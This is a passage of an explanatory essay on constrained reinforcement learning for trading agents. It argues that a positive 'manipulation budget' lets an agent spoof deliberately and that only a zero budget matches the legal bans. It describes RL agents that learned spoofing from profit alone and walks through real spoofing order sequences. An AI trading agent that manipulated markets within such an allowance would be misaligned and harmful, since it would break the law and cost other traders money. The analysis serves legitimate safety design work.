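# Manipulation budgets in constrained reinforcement learning and the legal ban on market manipulation

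## Constrained Markov decision processes and the ban on market manipulation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep the expected amount of some unwanted conduct at or below a limit that its designer picks. Engineers have long used this method for problems like network traffic, where the limit is on delay and everyone accepts that some delay will occur.

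Market manipulation is, roughly, trading or placing orders in a way that gives other people a false picture of supply, demand or price. The European Union and the United States both ban it. A firm that trains a trading agent under a constraint on manipulation therefore has to set a numerical limit on something the law forbids, and if that limit is above zero, it is not obvious what it means.

Reinforcement learning agents have learned to manipulate simulated markets. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent that starts with no stock and must end with none after 21 trading steps, so any profit has to come from moving the price. In their market, the lasting effect of a trade on the price grows much more slowly than the size of the trade. With the exponent they chose, ten purchases of one unit raise the price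 about eight times as much as a single sale of ten units lowers it. A trader can therefore profit by buying in small pieces and selling in large ones. The agent wasn't given the market's equations, but when volatility was moderate it learned profitable round trips from reward alone. It also outperformed a conventional method that had the right equations but had to estimate their parameters from noisy data. At low volatility the conventional method did better, and at high volatility neither method found a profitable strategy. "Manipulation" here has its economic meaning, a round trip that makes money on average purely through its effect on prices, which differs somewhat from the legal meaning.

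### A trading agent and its budget

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes an agent that trades in a simulated stock market. At each step, the agent observes a *state*, a handful of yes-or-no facts such as whether it holds stock, whether it has unfilled orders, and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It then takes one of six *actions*: buy at the going price, offer to buy slightly below that price, refresh such an offer after the market has moved, sell everything it holds, cancel all its open orders, or do nothing. The *reward* is the gain or loss in dollars when it sells, minus a small charge for every message it sends to the exchange.

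A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose its action in each situation. For example, part of a trading agent's policy might be "if you hold nothing and the price looks low, buy." An *episode* is one complete run, such as a day or a year of trading, after which the designer adds up the totals. Training is the search for a policy with a high expected total reward per episode.

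Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the current state and action hold everything relevant to what happens next. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps a second running total beside the reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, go through seven common ways of writing the constraint. One of the most popular, leaving out the discounting of later steps, is this:

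$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

The policy is $\pi$, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps. The reward for that step is $r$. The *constraint cost*, $c$, is the number added each time the agent does what the constraint is meant to limit. In the simplest case, it is 1 for an act of manipulation and 0 for anything else. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the market's random movements and the agent's own random choices when the agent follows $\pi$. The *budget*, $d$, is the most constraint cost the agent may accumulate on average. The field itself uses the word "budget". For example, *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) studies agents that must stay within their budget at every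 moment, which is a stricter requirement than the one above.

The term "cost" can be misleading in a financial setting, because $c$ is not an amount of money and is not subtracted from profit. A manipulative trade that makes 500 dollars adds 500 to the total reward and 1 to the total cost.

The second half of the formula contains an expectation, so the constraint limits an average. With a budget of one, a policy that produces three violations in one year and none in the next two can satisfy the constraint. The policy is still working as trained in the year with three violations, because the training objective allowed for such years.

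All of this is normal in the problems for which CMDPs were developed. The standard reference is Altman's 1999 book, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as being about a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses down and throughput up. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* cites similar work on networks, in which an operator maximizes traffic while meeting limits on delay. Every network has some delay, and delivering a packet late is not illegal, so a threshold above zero is the only sensible choice in these problems.

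### One round of spoofing, and the two bans

Most machine-learning work on manipulation concerns spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel before they trade, usually to give a false picture of supply or demand. Judge Ripple's US appeals court opinion in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one real sequence order by order. Coscia traded copper futures with programs he had commissioned for the purpose. The prices below are in the exchange's units, in which the smallest step, or tick, is 5.

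1. Coscia placed a small order to sell five contracts at 32755, which was above the market price.
2. He then placed large orders to buy, at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Demand seemed to be rising, the price followed, and his five contracts sold at 32755.
3. Now he needed to buy five contracts back for less. He placed a small order to buy at 32750 and, on the other side, large orders to sell 184 contracts in all, first at 32770 and then at 32765.
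4. The market seemed to be filling up with sellers. The price dropped, and he bought his five contracts at 32750.
5. He cancelled the large orders at once.

The sequence took about two-thirds of a second and gained one tick on five contracts. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million, or some tens of dollars each time. His programmer testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy", which the programmer understood to mean provoking a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The court upheld Coscia's conviction.

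Most of those orders look ordinary individually, since traders place and cancel large orders all day. The individual actions of Byrd's agent look ordinary too, and none is named "spoof". Byrd wrote an honest policy and a spoofing policy by hand, and both begin by buying stock. The honest policy then waits for its target price and sells. The spoofing policy already has all the stock it needs, but it keeps offering to buy more just below the market price, refreshes those offers as the price moves, and cancels them after it has sold. When Byrd replaced the hand-written spoofer with a learning agent rewarded only for profit, the agent learned to spoof on its own. Because $c$ depends on one state and one action, while spoofing is a property of a whole sequence, the state has to include enough recent history to show the sequence.

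Article 15 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), better known as the Market Abuse Regulation, reads: "A person shall not engage in or attempt to engage in market manipulation." An earlier article defines market manipulation to include orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and expressly includes orders from algorithmic strategies.

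Coscia was convicted under a narrower American provision, section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Prohibited transactions*. It bans spoofing on registered futures and swaps venues, where spoofing means placing an order to buy or sell "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". For spoofing in shares, US authorities use the general fraud and manipulation provisions of securities law.

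### What the budget counts

Including manipulation in the formula requires deciding what $c$ measures. The obvious choice is to count acts, but that requires defining a single act, and a 2026 case shows how much the count depends on the definition. The complaint by the SEC (2026), the US securities regulator, against Mingran Wang, a day trader in California, includes a second-by-second table. On 23 January 2023, Wang placed nine small sell orders in the US-traded certificates of Mabuchi Motor, a Japanese company, and cancelled most of them within seconds. The best price on offer fell from 7.38 dollars to about 7.04, and he bought 4,400 shares through a different broker. The next day he reversed the scheme, placing 17 buy orders, and sold all the shares for a profit of about 1,270 dollars.

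That could count as one violation, two, or 26. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the Justice Department's parallel criminal case cited more than 3,000 "instances" over the life of the scheme. The SEC described a single scheme that covered more than 150 securities and lasted three years. Coscia's ten weeks of trading could be counted as about 50 trading days, tens of thousands of rounds, or more than 450,000 large orders. A limit of "at most one a year" could therefore allow almost no manipulation or almost any amount, depending on what the designer counts as one violation.

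A designer could instead limit the probability that any act happens at all. If $N$ is the number of acts in an episode, the requirement becomes $\Pr_{\pi}(N \ge 1) \le \delta$ for some small $\delta$. Wachi and colleagues call this a joint chance constraint, and it can rank agents very differently from a limit on the expected count. Take one agent that spoofs on exactly one day every year, and another that is honest in 249 years out of 250 and spoofs on all 250 trading days of the remaining one. Both average one spoofing day a year. The probability of a year with any spoofing in it is 100% for the one-day-a-year agent and 0.4% for the other. The two measures do have a link, an inequality that Ono and colleagues used in 2015, as Wachi and colleagues report, to replace the limit on probability with a stricter limit on an expected count, which is easier to work with:

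$$\Pr_{\pi}(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N]$$

If the expected number of violations is at most 0.01, the probability of at least one violation is therefore at most 1%. A limit of 1 would allow even a policy that is certain to commit a violation.

In practice, $c$ may well come from a detector, a program that scores how closely a sequence of orders resembles manipulation. Byrd trained one that reads 20 consecutive actions and returns a value between 0 and 1. If $c$ is that score, one blatant sequence can use up a budget of 1, but so can a hundred sequences that score 0.01 each, all of which may be honest. Such a budget limits resemblance to manipulation, and ordinary trading uses up some of it. Two firms could therefore both set $d = 1$ and mean different things, and a reader who saw only that number could not tell which firm had allowed for a crime.

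### An agent with 250 trading days

A small invented example makes the consequences easier to compute. An agent trades on 250 days a year, and a year is one episode. On an honest day it earns 10,000 dollars. On a spoofing day it earns 50,000 dollars, and the day counts as one violation however many rounds of spoofing it contains. There are no fines, no days better suited to spoofing than others, and no doubt about which days were which. If $N$ is the number of spoofing days, the year's profit in dollars is

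$$10{,}000\,(250 - N) + 50{,}000\,N = 2{,}500{,}000 + 40{,}000\,N$$

A year of honest trading earns 2.5 million dollars, and a year of spoofing every day earns 12.5 million. Each day of spoofing adds 40,000 dollars. The constrained problem is to maximize the expected annual profit subject to $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] \le d$.

The figures are invented but plausible. Coscia made 1.4 million dollars over about 50 trading days, or about 28,000 dollars a day, which is the same order of magnitude as the extra 40,000 here. Counting violations by the day favors the spoofer, because Coscia's whole campaign would count as only about 50 violations. The biggest simplification is assuming perfect knowledge of which days were honest, which no real firm or regulator has.

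The problem is well formed with a budget $d$ of 0, 1, 17.5 or 250, although at 250 the constraint has no effect. The law does not supply a value for $d$. Neither Article 15 nor the American ban on spoofing sets a period or a number. European lawmakers do set an annual threshold in Article 19 of the same regulation, which requires senior managers to report their dealings in their own company's shares only once the total for the calendar year reaches a set amount. That rule has the form of a budget, with a running total, a period and a number.

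## The case for a small positive budget

An engineer choosing a value for $d$ has good reasons to pick one that is small but above zero. Limits on expected cost are the best-understood constraints in reinforcement learning. When the states and actions are finite in number, a designer can rewrite a CMDP with such a limit as a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is very large. For problems too big for that, free software libraries offer many training algorithms that take the cost limit as a setting. Zero is an awkward setting for these algorithms because many of the convergence proofs assume that some policy stays strictly under the budget, and no policy can commit fewer than zero violations.

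Markets are also noisy. An honest agent may place a large order and then cancel it when the price jumps a second later, which looks much like spoofing in the trading records. If the designer sets the budget to zero, the agent may learn to stop placing large orders, or to stop trading. A small positive budget leaves room for such accidents, and the designer can make it arbitrarily small, such as one violation a year or one in a hundred years. Supporters can add that no firm guarantees perfect behavior from its human traders either.

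However, a human trader's violations differ from those that fit within an agent's budget. If a trader breaks the rules despite training and supervision, that is a *residual violation*, one that occurs although the firm designed its system to allow none. A violation within the budget is a *permitted violation*, because the training objective allows it. A budget meant for accidents would be fairly harmless if the agent used it only for accidents, but whether it does depends on how the training works.

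### How the agent comes to spend its budget

Most training methods for CMDPs turn the limit into a price. Write $R$ for the agent's total profit in an episode and $N$ for its number of violations. The method combines the two in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The new symbol $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. It works as an exchange rate, in dollars per violation, between two quantities that otherwise have no common unit. Training then goes back and forth between the policy and the multiplier:

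1. With $\lambda$ fixed, the agent trains for a while on an ordinary reward, which is its profit minus $\lambda$ dollars for each violation.
2. The training program compares the average number of violations in recent episodes, $\bar{N}$, with the budget.
3. If $\bar{N}$ is above $d$, the program raises $\lambda$. If $\bar{N}$ is below $d$, it lowers $\lambda$, though never below zero. A common rule is $\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar{N} - d)\}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

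When this process settles, the final value $\lambda^{*}$ has a useful meaning. It is the *shadow price* of the budget, the extra expected profit the agent would gain if the designer raised the budget by one unit. The solution also satisfies a condition that mathematicians call complementary slackness:

$$\lambda^{*}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[N] - d\bigr) = 0$$

Because the product is zero, either the shadow price is zero, in which case a bigger budget would bring no extra profit, or the agent uses exactly $d$ violations on average. An agent that could profit from more manipulation than the budget allows will therefore use the whole budget.

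If breaking the limit would be more profitable, the best policy within it uses the whole budget. This can be shown without the multiplier. Suppose a proposed policy averages three violations a year under a budget of five, and a more profitable policy, such as spoofing every day, breaks the limit. At the start of each year, the agent could toss a heavily weighted coin and follow the spoofing policy on heads and the proposed policy on tails. If heads is rare enough, the average stays at or below five and expected profit rises, so the proposed policy wasn't the best. The same argument applies to any policy that leaves part of the budget unused.

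A budget meant to allow for accidents also permits deliberate violations, because the constraint limits only their combined total. If honest trading produces three accidental violations a year and the budget is five, the most profitable policy adds two deliberate ones.

### Five spoofing days a year

In the 250-day example, each day of spoofing adds 40,000 dollars to a year that would otherwise earn 2.5 million. With a budget of five, the best expected profit is

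$$2{,}500{,}000 + 40{,}000 \times 5 = 2{,}700{,}000$$

and the shadow price is 40,000 dollars, since a sixth day would add that much. Many different policies reach this maximum. An agent could spoof each day with probability 2%, or spoof on five fixed dates. It could also make a single random draw on the first morning of the year and, with probability 2%, spoof on all 250 days.

| Policy | Expected profit | Average spoofing days | Spoofing days in a given year | Chance of any spoofing in a year |
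|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance each day | 2.7 million dollars | 5 | Varies, mostly 1 to 10 | 99.4% |
| Five fixed dates | 2.7 million dollars | 5 | Always 5 | 100% |
| One 2% draw for the whole year | 2.7 million dollars | 5 | 0 or 250 | 2% |

The 99.4% is $1 - 0.98^{250}$. The agent with a daily 2% chance exceeds five days in about 38% of years, even though it meets the constraint. A compliance officer would presumably care a great deal which of these agents the firm was running, but they score equally in the CMDP.

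Which of these agents the firm gets may depend on technical details. An agent with no record of the date or of earlier random draws can only spoof with the same probability each day, such as 2%, because its state is the same every morning. To spoof on fixed dates, the agent needs the date in its state. A standard technique can produce even the year-long draw, which looks contrived. In this example, the best policy is to spoof every day if $\lambda$ is below 40,000 and never to spoof if $\lambda$ is above it, so the policy tends to swing between these extremes during training. Some convergence guarantees cover only a mixture, in which the firm keeps all the policies from training and draws one at random for each episode. If 2% of the saved policies spoof every day and the rest never do, that mixture is the agent with the year-long draw.

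Real trading days also differ. Suppose that on ten of the 250 days the market is so thin that spoofing adds 200,000 dollars instead of 40,000, and that the agent can recognize those days. With a budget of five, it spoofs only on thin days, the expected profit rises to 3.5 million dollars, and the shadow price is 200,000. With a budget of 15, it spoofs on all ten thin days and five ordinary ones, and the shadow price drops back to 40,000. Accidental violations would fall more or less at random across the year, but the agent uses its budgeted violations on the days when a false price is worth the most to it. Since much of its gain comes at other traders' expense, those are likely to be the days when other traders lose the most.

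A very small budget does limit the harm. With $d = 0.01$, the agent in the original example gains an expected 400 dollars a year from spoofing, which is negligible for a firm earning 2.5 million. But the shadow price is still 40,000 dollars, so the agent has as much to gain from each further violation as before, and it still uses its whole budget. The total amount of spoofing also depends on whether the designer sets the budget per agent or per firm, and per day or per year. A firm with 500 such agents is back to an expected five spoofing days a year, and an agent with a budget of 0.01 per *day* averages two and a half a year. At 400 dollars an agent, profit is a poor reason to keep the budget above zero, so the remaining reason is the convenience of the training methods.

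### Whether manipulation pays

If manipulation were unprofitable, $\lambda$ would fall to zero and none of this would matter much. It is therefore important whether learning agents find profitable manipulation.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who deals in two contracts while prices are rising. The trader can take four honest actions, take manipulative versions of the same four, or do nothing. In a simulation on stock index prices from 1995, the manipulative strategy produced the most growth. But spoofing and its effect on the market were built into the model, so the result is weak evidence of whether an agent would discover spoofing on its own.

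Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, gave their agent no separate action for manipulation. The agent is a market maker, a trader who offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. At each step it can place a small or a large limit order, which names a price and waits for someone to accept it. It can also trade immediately with a market order, which costs it the spread, or do nothing. Its reward rises with its wealth and falls if it holds or owes a lot of stock. The state records the agent's current holding and whether the waiting orders in the market are mostly to buy, mostly to sell, or balanced.

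Other traders react to the balance of waiting buy and sell orders. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, an offer to sell Apple shares had a 58% chance of filling within five seconds when buy orders dominated, and a 44% chance when sell orders did. An agent that wants to sell can therefore place a large buy order first, wait for the market to look buy-heavy, and then place its sell order. Like Byrd's agent, it can manipulate the market using only ordinary actions.

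The main theorem gives two conditions under which the best policy contains such manipulative sequences for a range of penalties on holdings. Sell orders must fill more readily than buy orders when the market is buy-heavy, and buy orders more readily than sell orders when it is sell-heavy. Apple, Amazon and Intel all met both conditions, whether the agent acted every five seconds, every second or every half second. The result applies to any learning algorithm that reaches the best policy.

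*Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the model further, also finds that an agent with a weaker penalty on large holdings manipulates more often, and this holds for all the Nasdaq stocks it examines. A designer would normally use that penalty to control financial risk, but it also affects how much the agent would gain from a larger manipulation budget. Some of the misleading orders aren't spoofing in the usual sense. Sometimes the agent would benefit if its large buy order filled, because the buy-heavy market would then help it resell quickly at a profit. A constraint that counts only orders the agent would rather cancel than have filled would miss these.

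The theorem describes only the best policy, which a real training run may not find. The basic model assumes that a large order always tips the market, although an extension only requires the order to make tipping more likely. The model also assumes that other traders keep reacting to the balance of orders in the same way and never learn to distrust it. Manipulation disappears from the model as the spread shrinks to zero, because the agent can then trade immediately at no cost.

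Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent that learned to make a round trip, buying at each of the first 20 steps and selling everything at the last. After 500 practice episodes at moderate volatility, it earned about a third as much as a simple two-speed strategy computed with full knowledge of the market. The conventional method lost money on average with the same amount of data.

However, only the high-volatility setting of the three was based on real prices, those of Microsoft shares in April 2018, and at that setting no method's profit could be distinguished from chance. The moderate setting is less than a fifth as volatile. This weakens the result as evidence about real markets, though perhaps less than it first appears, because the expected profit of a given strategy in the paper's model doesn't depend on volatility. Noise only makes the profit harder to detect, and a firm with much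 more data, or one that trades thousands of times a day, might still detect it. The paper suggests explicit constraints against manipulation, or other safe reinforcement learning methods, as future work, but doesn't discuss what the limit should be.

Opportunities to mislead seem common in at least one real market. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a model that estimates what a trader could gain by spoofing with a given order. When applied to cryptocurrency orders submitted from 4 to 7 December 2024, the model classed 31% of large orders as able to spoof the market. This figure measures only what the orders could do, and most of the people who placed them may have been honest.

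The evidence is good enough that a designer should expect the shadow price to be positive in some markets, and shouldn't assume the agent will leave its budget unused.

### Good cases that pay for bad ones

The habit of allowing some violations on average comes from research where it does little harm. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that have to reach goals or push objects while avoiding hazards. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in which the robot breaks a safety rule adds 1 to the constraint cost. The experiments set the limit at 25 per episode. OmniSafe, a popular library from Peking University, still uses 25 as the default limit in its standard Lagrangian algorithms.

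Because 25 is an average, a robot that spends 100 steps in hazard zones in one episode and none in the next three meets the limit. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since researchers need a common number to compare algorithms and the robots exist only in software. But if a trading firm used the same library, counted spoofing days toward the limit and forgot to change the default, it would allow 25 spoofing days a year. The agent in the 250-day example would use all of them to make an extra million dollars.

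The same averaging appears in the training of language models. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, scored each model answer separately for helpfulness and harm, with harm scores positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. They wanted every answer to have a harm score of zero or less, but that is hard to train for directly, so they limited the average instead. Very safe answers can then offset dangerous ones. For example, nine answers that score −1 and one that scores +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. Peng and colleagues (2024) named this problem "safety interference" and proposed penalizing the violation on each prompt separately, so that a good answer to one prompt cannot offset a bad answer to another.

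A count of spoofing days can't go below zero so, unlike a safe answer, an honest day never has negative cost. Averaging still lets the agent use allowance from one period in another. This makes sense in network traffic, where a fast hour can make up for a slow one. It is much harder to see how the agent's honesty in April helps a trader who bought at a false price in March.

### Sanctions as prices

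There is also an argument from law and economics for tolerating some violations. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain from a crime against the punishment they expect. In the simplest version, someone who is indifferent to risk breaks the law when

$$g > p f$$

where $g$ is the gain, $p$ the probability of punishment and $f$ the fine. Becker's main question was how much a society should spend on catching and punishing people. Preventing the last few offenses can cost more than those offenses do in harm, so there is an optimal amount of crime, as the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics puts it, at which society's total loss is smallest. That amount is usually above zero.

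Easterbrook and Fischel (1982), in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers*, turned Becker's advice to governments into advice for firms. Their article is about takeovers, and it argues that managers aren't free to pursue their own ideas of the public interest at investors' expense. In the footnotes, they went further and argued that managers have no ethical duty to obey economic regulations merely because the regulations exist. In their view, the penalty shows how much the legislature wants firms to give up to comply, and managers should break a rule if doing so is still profitable after paying the penalty. They excluded violence and other acts that people consider wrong in themselves. Market manipulation is hard to classify under this distinction because detailed financial regulations cover it, but it works by deceiving people, much as fraud does.

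Read this way, a fine is a Lagrange multiplier that the government chooses. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang's 2020 paper *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets* uses a model with this structure. An investor has five minutes to sell 30 shares and can spoof by placing large fake buy orders to attract buyers. For every second of spoofing, the model subtracts an expected fine from the investor's objective. With market data for Intel, honest selling brought in an average of $2,999.69, and spoofing with no fine raised this by $12.13. With a fine of 2.7 cents a second, the investor still spoofed and took in $7.07 more than by honest selling, before paying the fine. With a fine of four cents a second, the investor didn't spoof.

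The investor's 12-dollar gain from spoofing without a fine grows with the size of the trade. If each of the 30 units is a block of 300 shares, the gain is about 3,600 dollars in five minutes. In the 12-dollar case, an expected fine of four cents a second would be roughly enough to deter spoofing, because five minutes of nonstop spoofing would then cost about as much as the investor stood to gain. Spoofing also costs other traders money, which the investor's calculation leaves out. With no fine, the share price ended the five minutes about 52 cents higher than it would have under honest selling, and anyone who bought on the way up paid too much.

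This is a coherent way to think about fines, but it gives little support to a budget of five. Suppose regulators in the 250-day example catch one spoofing day in a hundred. If the fine is three million dollars, each spoofing day costs an expected 30,000 dollars and earns 40,000, so a firm that treats fines as prices spoofs every day. If the fine is five million, the expected cost is 50,000 and the firm never spoofs. No fine makes five the single best number. If spoofing pays more on some days than on others, some fines make a number in between the best choice, but then the fine determines the number. A firm that accepted the argument would subtract the expected fine from the agent's reward and would not need a budget. An engineer who picked five because the algorithm converges well has considered neither the fine nor the harm.

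The larger objection is that not every legal penalty is a price. Nance (1997), in *Guidance Rules and Enforcement Rules*, traces the confusion between the two to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only as a way to predict what courts will do to him. To the bad man, a parking fee and a parking fine of the same amount are the same thing. A person who looks to the law for guidance sees a difference, because the fee comes with permission to park. Nance thinks economists have often adopted the bad man's point of view, but that economics itself doesn't require it.

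*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) had already drawn the distinction in economic terms. A price is a payment for doing what the law permits, and a sanction is a penalty for doing what it forbids. Cooter argued that prices work best when officials can measure the harm an activity causes but don't know how much of the activity is desirable, and sanctions when officials know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm of departing from it. Spoofing looks much more like a case for sanctions. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have decided that they want none of it, and the losses are hard to measure because they are spread over many traders, most of whom never learn that they traded at a false price.

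Prices and sanctions also create different incentives. A price makes the total bill rise steadily as a person does more, while a sanction makes it jump at the line between lawful and unlawful conduct. Cooter expected people to respond mainly to where that line is, and much less to small changes in the penalty. A CMDP has a sharp line as well, since the training objective rules out any policy that averages more than $d$ violations. But with a budget of five, that line comes after an average of five spoofing days a year, while Article 15 and the American spoofing ban both put it before the first.

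## The case for a budget of zero

A budget of zero makes the training objective match Article 15 and the American spoofing ban, which prohibit even the first violation. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the legal argument for this approach for AI agents in general. It argues that designers should build agents to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit the person or firm the agents work for. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principal and obey the law only when breaking it would probably do the principal more harm than good. It compares the henchman to Holmes's bad man. An agent trained on profit minus the expected fine is a henchman in this sense. An agent with a budget of five comes close, since it breaks the law whenever that is profitable and stops only when its budget runs out.

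Some of their reasons apply well to a trading firm. A human trader who considers spoofing has to think about prison, and a firm relies on that fear when it supervises its staff, but a program has nothing of its own to lose. Firms also have to accept that some people are willing to break the law, whereas an agent's willingness to do so is a design choice. Company law also supports a budget of zero, contrary to Easterbrook and Fischel's advice to managers. US states charter companies only for lawful purposes, and directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their duty of good faith, however profitable the violation.

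O'Keefe and his co-authors do not go as far as demanding a budget of zero, however. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and they are unsure about other settings. They also accept that an agent might sometimes take an action that it thinks *may* be illegal, because the law is often unclear and because legal systems develop partly through disobedience. The law's lack of clarity gives little support to a budget of five, because that budget counts acts that the designer has already classified as manipulation. Doubt about borderline acts belongs in the definition of the constraint cost. The argument from disobedience could in principle cover knowing violations, but spoofing is an unlikely form of useful disobedience, since it works only while other traders fail to notice it.

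*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that O'Keefe co-wrote, treats compliance with the law as a minimum that other safety methods can build on. In its financial example, a legally aligned system would not trade on inside information. But the survey leaves open how much assurance is required, with options ranging from probabilistic specifications to formal guarantees. A firm could therefore accept the whole argument for law-following agents and still have to choose between a budget of zero and some other rule.

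*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) accepts the legal side of the proposal but doubts the engineering. It argues that no robust method can guarantee an advanced agent's compliance in advance, so the standard should assume that breaches will occur. On this view, the right human comparison is a generally law-abiding professional who occasionally slips and then faces detection and punishment. This is compatible with a budget of zero, because the professional's slips are residual violations that nobody permitted beforehand. A firm can set a training objective that allows no breaches and still expect some, watch for them and prepare to respond.

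### Why an average of zero means none at all

A limit on an average can serve as a total ban if the budget is zero. No year can count as less than zero, so honest years can't make up for a year of constant spoofing, as they could with a budget of five.

The proof is short. Suppose a policy satisfies $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] = 0$, and let $p$ be the probability of at least one violation in a year. Years with a violation add at least $1 \times p$ to the average, and the other years add nothing, so

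$$0 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] \ge p \ge 0$$

and $p$ must be zero. The result also holds for a constraint cost $C$ that can take fractional values, such as a detector's score. For any positive number $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr_{\pi}(C \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]}{\varepsilon} = 0$$

The cases $\varepsilon = 1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on together cover every positive value of $C$, and each has probability zero, so $C$ is zero with probability 1. Conversely, a cost that is certain to be zero has an average of zero. The two requirements are therefore the same, and a designer can express a total ban in a CMDP by setting $d = 0$, with no new mathematics.

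The proof holds only if the cost is never negative. The helpfulness and harm example in the previous section had a limit of zero but still allowed a dangerous answer, because safe answers had negative scores. Similarly, if a firm gave its agent a cost of −1 for each honest day, the agent could offset manipulation with honest days and stay within a budget of zero.

A budget of zero removes several problems from earlier sections. It no longer matters whether the firm counts Wang's two days of trading as one violation, two or 26, provided that every method of counting covers the same conduct. The period doesn't matter either, since zero a day is zero a year, and 500 agents with a budget of zero have a combined budget of zero. In the 250-day example, all three policies that tied for the best score under a budget of five violate the constraint. Only honest trading satisfies it, and it earns 2.5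 million dollars instead of 2.7 million.

The shadow price is still 40,000 dollars, so an agent trained for profit would have a strong incentive to spoof if the constraint stopped applying.

### Almost-sure constraints

A requirement that must hold with probability one is called an *almost-sure constraint*. It need not be a ban. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study an agent that may suffer up to $\Delta$ units of damage in an episode and must never exceed that number:

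$$\Pr_{\pi}\!\left(\sum_{t} D_t \le \Delta\right) = 1$$

Here $D_t$ is 1 if step $t$ causes damage and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example of the constraint, an agent can only go left or right. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was. Going right ends the episode. With $\Delta = 5$, the best policy is to go left five times and then right.

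An agent that chooses based only on its current position can't follow this policy, because its position is the same every time. If it goes left with any positive probability, it could go left six times in a row, which the constraint forbids. Its only acceptable policy is to go right immediately and earn nothing.

The usual constraint instead limits average damage. When that limit is five, the best policy that depends only on position goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It causes five units of damage on average, but more than five in about 33% of episodes and at least 20 in about 2.6%.

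The agent needs to keep track of the damage so far. Castellano and colleagues add a *remaining budget* to the state, which starts at $\Delta$ and falls by one whenever damage occurs. They prove that an agent that sees this number along with the ordinary state can do as well as one that remembers its entire history. In the enlarged problem, failure means suffering damage when the remaining budget is already zero. The proof uses the equivalence at zero, where requiring that failure never happen is the same as requiring that the expected number of failures be zero.

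The next step is to work out which actions are safe. Let $k_*(s,a)$ be the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be sure of staying within its limit. It satisfies a recursion:

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s'}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a')\Bigr]$$

The maximum is taken over every possible next state $s'$, however unlikely. The term $\mathbf{1}_d$ is 1 if damage is possible on the way to $s'$ and 0 otherwise. Taking the minimum means assuming that the agent then continues as safely as it can. A computer starts with zero for every action and applies the formula repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. In the two-action example, going right needs a budget of 0. Going left needs 1, which is one unit of damage plus the 0 needed to go right afterwards. The agent may go either way if it has at least one unit of budget remaining, and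 must go right if it has none.

The same calculation works for orders. Suppose a designer counts a violation whenever an agent sells stock and its large buy order then disappears unfilled. Placing the buy order needs no budget, because the agent can still wait or withdraw the order before selling. Selling while the order is open needs a budget of one if a dropped connection could then cancel the order. An agent with no budget left may therefore place the order, but it may not sell until the order has filled or the agent has withdrawn it. This holds however unlikely a dropped connection is, so a chance of one in ten million is enough to forbid the sale.

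Only a budget of $\Delta = 0$ amounts to a ban. An almost-sure constraint with $\Delta = 5$ would rule out the year with 250 spoofing days, but it would still permit five spoofing days every year, and a profit-seeking agent would use them.

### Removed actions and shields

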